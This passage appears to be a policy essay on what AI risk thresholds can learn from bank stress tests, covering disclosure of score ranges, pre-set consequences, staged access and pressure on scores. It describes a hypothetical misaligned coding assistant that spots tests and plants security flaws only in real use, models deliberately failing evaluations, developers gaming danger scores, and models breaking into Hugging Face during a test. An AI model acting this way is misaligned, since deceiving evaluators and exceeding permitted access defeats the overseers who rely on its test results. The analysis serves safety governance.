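A perplexity figure is much more precise than a phrase like "many hardened systems", and a developer can calculate it during training, before a model can do anything dangerous. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same figure could differ widely in how much they know about viruses or hacking. It also depends on the text used and on how the model divides that text into pieces. According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that values are hard to compare between companies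 and that the measure misses gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. OpenAI has published figures on its own progress in perplexity, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

Altman and Brockman would combine perplexity with other tests and focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They did not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

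## Which lessons from bank stress tests carry over to AI thresholds?

Bank stress tests are a better guide for AI developers on what to publish and how to set consequences in advance than on how to grade those consequences. Grading carries over less well because a bank that runs short of capital can raise more, while nobody can undo a catastrophe that an AI model helped cause.

Among writers who have compared the two fields, Mehta (2026) goes furthest. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* turns six parts of Basel III, the international bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis, into controls on the AI systems that developers use in their own work. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on experts from eight fields, and Judge's contribution to the project, which has the same title, covers bank stress tests. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook,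 argues in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan that examiners should work inside AI companies as they do inside large American banks.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to examine what a passed test proves if the model may be acting strategically. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) applies Bayesian persuasion to AI, but to model what people choose to tell an AI system rather than what a tester chooses to tell the public, as in bank stress tests. Comparisons here without a named source are inferences from the banking record.

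### Publish the measurement and its error

In his 2025 speech for the Federal Reserve, Barr called the bank-by-bank results the most important disclosure from the 2009 stress test. Later tests also published results for each bank, but supervisors have been much less open about how large the errors in the ratios might be.

An AI developer that announces a threshold was "not reached" could also publish the model's score with a range, the number of attempts, and the score that would have changed its decision. METR already publishes ranges. OpenAI published some of Astra's scores, but not the score that would have changed its decision.

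A range can also mislead. Running the same test 100 times shows how much the score varies by chance, but not whether the testers chose the right tasks or got the best out of the model. Banks have a similar problem. *Are stress tests still worth the stress?* (Aikman, 2026) describes the Bank of England's 2021 scenario, which began with a fall in global growth of about seven standard deviations, far beyond the shocks banks normally use to calibrate their models. A margin of error based on past data would be little use here. It therefore helps to publish the result under several methods, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the gap between 11 and 270 hours was more informative than the range around either figure.

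Publishing results can also help attackers. A list of the steps in making a pathogen that a model explains well would be useful to someone planning to misuse the model. Bank regulators hide results for a different reason, to prevent runs, and the economic models of coarse verdicts don't cover misuse. A developer can publish the score and range and show the tasks only to an outside tester, though the public then has to trust that tester.

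### Settle the line and the consequence beforehand

A regulator loses the benefit of a rule if it can't commit to following it, as the example of the 100 banks showed. In 2018 the Fed had a published minimum, but it explained only afterwards why three banks that fell below that minimum would get a milder grade than an objection.

The US government has improvised more with AI than with bank stress tests. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Without a published standard, developers can't tell which results would lead to a restriction, and outsiders can't tell whether the government would treat the next company the same way.

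*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into categories. The agencies would publish the levels within six months.

Those who set AI thresholds early might put them in the wrong places, or soon have to move them, as the EBA did in 2011. The experts in Microsoft's project agreed that early design choices are hard to undo. The project's studies of genome editing and nanoscience suggest that risk thresholds are difficult to set before a technology has a particular use.

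A threshold that is too low can also be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for, say, hospitals. In one case, a minimum safety level that binds only the specialist makes the final product less safe than having no rule, likely because the builder leaves the safety work to the specialist. To use invented figures, the builder might contribute 1.0 units of safety and the specialist 0.5 without a rule, for a total of 1.5. If the law requires 1.2 from the specialist's product, the builder might contribute nothing and the specialist only 1.2.

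Mehta adds that if stricter rules start at a milestone, developers may race to cross it before the rules tighten, or conceal their progress.

These are good reasons to choose lines carefully, but not to choose them after the results are in. A tester can set both the line and the procedure for changing it in advance. Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting rules at least once a year, with an emergency route for new dangers. A developer that rewrites a threshold could also report its next few models' results against both the old and new wordings. If Anthropic did this for CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, outsiders could see whether the 2026 rewording changed any verdict.

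### Scale the consequence where it can be scaled

The US capital buffer grows with a bank's projected loss, so a small error in the estimate changes the buffer only slightly. Mehta wants AI safeguards to work similarly. His main measure, effective compute-at-risk, multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can reach. A model with 100 units of computing power, an independence factor of 0.8 and a reach factor of 0.5 scores 40. If the developer limits access so that the reach factor drops to 0.05, the score falls to 4, and the developer may use lighter controls.

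He would also count the hours that experts spend attacking the model. An hour with full access to its internals would count five times as much as an hour using only the public interface. A model that had been tested little would need stronger safeguards, so a developer couldn't save money by skipping tests.

Access is the easiest consequence to adjust by degree. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would try to misuse a model, but only one in 100,000 vetted customers would. If a developer released the model to 10 million people, about 1,000 of them would try to misuse it. If it released the model to 5,000 vetted customers, there would be about a 5% chance that any of them would try. The developer can start with the smaller group and widen access as safeguards improve.

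Staged access doesn't work if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because the developer can't recall the copies. The decision to publish therefore needs a pass/fail threshold. Staged access also doesn't limit what a model does inside the company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so limiting customers would not have prevented it. Some internal controls can be graded too, such as which tools a model may use, but a developer may also have to decide whether to run the model at all.

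Graded controls also have no natural stopping point. If each extension of access adds only a little risk, a developer under pressure from rivals can reach full release without anyone having decided that full release was safe. A threshold forces someone to make that decision. Mehta combines the two by applying graded controls all the time and tightening them at once when a model crosses a threshold declared in advance. American capital rules similarly add a variable buffer to a fixed minimum.

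### Expect pressure on a number that costs money

Once stress test results affected how much banks could pay out, banks argued about the models, bought hedges that worked only in the test and threatened to sue. AI developers would have at least as much reason to dispute a score that could stop a release. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the part it can't cancel is about $800 million a week, whether or not it releases models.

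A developer could lower a danger score without making its model safer by testing with weak prompts, or by training the model to refuse the kinds of question in the test. Mehta compares this with banks that use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets and choose favourable assumptions. The Basel rules now set a floor at 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If a bank's model gives €60 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. For AI, Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and wants developers to publish both their own figure and the standard one, so that outsiders can see the gap.

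Barr and Tarullo propose to reduce the pressure on the stress test by no longer using it to set capital requirements. By analogy, there could be two kinds of AI test. A public institute could run exploratory tests and publish what it finds, while a simpler, more stable test would decide which safeguards a developer must have. The institute could change the exploratory tests often, which would address a 2019 warning by Powell, quoted by Tarullo, that stress tests risk becoming "a compliance exercise" if they do not evolve.

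Hughes proposes an exercise in which companies would have to show that their staff could override or shut down an AI system that had taken control of a power grid, payment system or transport network, in scenarios the companies had not seen beforehand. He says the Fed likewise keeps its stress test scenarios secret, but the Fed kept parts of its models secret, not its scenarios. Still, surprise is probably more useful in a shutdown drill than in a capital calculation.

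The main difficulty is that banks would still face binding capital rules if the Fed stopped tying capital requirements to the stress test, whereas, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, no US law requires AI developers' safety practices to adequately address the risks of advanced AI. The results of an AI test that only informs would therefore often go to people who can't act on them, so AI needs binding rules first.

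Pressure on regulators doesn't always succeed, either. *Bank Stress Testing*, a summary of research into whether banks had captured their regulators, reports that the large US trading banks faced tougher tests than other banks in every respect the researchers examined. The Fed had legal power over those banks, though, and AI testers have no such power over developers. Secrecy also has a drawback. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, argues that as the Fed publishes less about its tests, it becomes harder to see whether banks are copying its models.

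### Readers will draw a line anyway

Two articles treated the Fed's stress test, a capital calculation, as an exam even after the Fed dropped its quantitative objection. Four years after that change, GIS Reports' *Uncovering the flaws in bank stress testing* (2024) reported that banks had "passed" that year's test. American Banker's *Stress testing the stress tests* compares a later result, in which all 32 banks came through the hypothetical recession, to a class where everyone gets an A, and the columnist suspected that the test was too easy.

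Readers will probably set their own pass marks for AI scores too. A time horizon of 11 hours has no pass mark, but a journalist can ask whether the model can do "a day's work", and eight hours then becomes the line. A tester that publishes only a number should therefore add points of comparison, such as the scores of earlier models and human experts, and explain what a higher score would mean for safety.

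The choice of baseline can change the verdict on a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, but use different baselines. A model might add a lot of risk compared with a search engine and almost none compared with the previous model. Two developers could therefore both report "no significant increase" but mean different things because their baselines differ.

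Unofficial pass/fail lines also have advantages. The different counts of failing banks in 2025 showed outsiders what each line measured. A regulator that sets an official line to prevent confusion also takes on responsibility for the banks that score just above it.

### Where the comparison breaks

A stress test can subtract a bank's losses from its capital because both are measured in money. Evaluators can't subtract a model's 91.5% refusal rate from its score on a hacking test to get the danger that remains. Mehta notes that AI ability also has no accounting identity for an auditor to check, and no market in which lenders and investors keep repricing a developer's risk.

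*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold that public debate often mixes up. A risk threshold is based on the likelihood and severity of harm, a capability threshold on what a model can do, and a compute threshold on the computing power used to train it. Compute thresholds are useful only for picking out models that need a closer look. Developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that this leaves out the threat landscape, which also affects risk. The same hacking ability is more dangerous when more criminals want to use it.

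Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way towards a common unit, which is dollars. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants the same done for the most severe AI risks. Dollar estimates would let people compare a cyberattack with a pandemic, but they would depend heavily on assumptions because there are no past AI disasters to learn from.

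**Developers test their own models.** European banks also calculate their own results, but they use a common method and supervisors scrutinize the work. AI developers usually have neither a common method nor a supervisor. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends that banks and supervisors each build their own models and run their tests at the same time. An outside tester could do the same for AI only if the developer cooperated. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent, because before 2008 the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the top ratings were badly wrong.

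**Tests may miss abilities.** According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), current tests are extremely likely to miss important threats or fail to bring out everything a model can do. Testers can partly compensate with advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. This works only while the developer keeps the weights secure, since anyone who stole them could also remove the safety training.

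Unlike a loan portfolio, an AI model might notice that it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues describe a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it aims to plant security flaws in its code. The developer runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no flaw, uses the assistant 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant planted flaws at random in 1% of tasks, it would almost never pass all 1,000 tests, so the chance that an assistant with a clean record was misaligned would be below one in 20,000.

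But if the assistant can tell a test from real use, it can behave well in every test and plant flaws afterwards, so the chance that it is misaligned stays at 50% even after it passes. With the same numbers, a misaligned assistant that couldn't tell tests from real use and wanted to plant as many flaws as possible would do best by planting one in about every 1,000 tasks. It would pass the tests 37% of the time and plant about four flaws on average, compared with up to 10,000 if it could tell.

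**A single event can cause the harm.** In 2014 European banks had up to nine months to fill a shortfall. According to the opinion piece in Common Dreams, insurance, bonds and capital requirements all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which isn't true of a catastrophe. Judge writes that the American test of 2009 could be rigorous because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion to back the government's guarantee, and that regulators otherwise hesitate to run a public exercise that might reveal bad news. An AI tester has no similar backing to offer, so the threshold has to leave enough room to act before any harm occurs. A developer can still fix some shortfalls by adding safeguards before release, as OpenAI did with Astra.

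A bank that falls below a hurdle can recover within a year, and the next test shows whether it has. Once one of a developer's models crosses a capability threshold, later ones usually cross it too, and readers soon learn little from the same verdict, as with GPT-6.1 Terra's routine launch at the Critical level. Developers therefore need to define the next threshold before they reach the current one.

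Mehta's measure partly avoids this by scoring a model's independence and reach against the most advanced systems of the day, but a model's score can then fall even though its abilities haven't changed. If the frontier doubles, an independence score of 0.8 drops to 0.4. Risk itself can fall if defenders improve, for example by fixing the software flaws that a model can exploit, so a model could cross a risk-based threshold in either direction.

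### One result reported three ways

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack on a company's network in 14 of 40 attempts, a success rate of 35%. The developer's danger threshold is 40%. Allowing only for chance, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 50%, and there is roughly a one in four chance that it is above 40%.

| Format | What the developer announces |
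|---|---|
| Verdict | The model has not reached the threshold |
| Score with error | 35%, with a range of 22% to 50% |
| Tiered safeguard | Only vetted customers get the hacking features |

When a company announces only a verdict, most of the pressure comes from inside the company, before the announcement. Outsiders can only ask for the score. Two more successes would have brought the model to 40%. If staff had stopped two attempts early because of a time limit, commercial managers would have wanted to count them as failures, and safety staff might have disagreed. If the model had succeeded four times out of 40, nobody would have had much reason to argue about those two attempts.

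If a model's result is reported as a score with a range, researchers, journalists and legislators can press the developer to explain why it is releasing a model that has, for example, a one-in-four chance of exceeding the developer's own threshold. The developer has a reason to challenge an outside tester's method, but it won't always want a lower score. A company that sells security tools may want a high hacking score to impress customers. Competitors would also care about the score, since buyers could compare it with the scores of rival models.

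The tiered format needs a rule for assigning models to tiers. For example, a model could go on general release if the top of its range is below 20%, to vetted customers if the top is between 20% and 40%, and stay inside the company if it is higher. Here the top is 50%, so the model would have to stay inside. The developer would press whoever writes the rule to use the 35% score instead, which would put the model in the middle tier shown in the table. Customers who wanted access would probably support the change. If the government writes the rule, this pressure becomes lobbying, some of which the public can see, but if the company writes its own rule, its sales staff press its safety staff in private.

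The developer can also earn the middle tier by testing more. With 400 attempts and the same 35% success rate, the range would narrow to about 30% to 40%, with its top at 39.8%, just under the 40% line. This is useful because it gives the developer a reason to measure the model better. But if the model had deliberately failed some of its attempts, the extra testing would narrow the range around a success rate that was too low, and the rule would loosen the safeguards.
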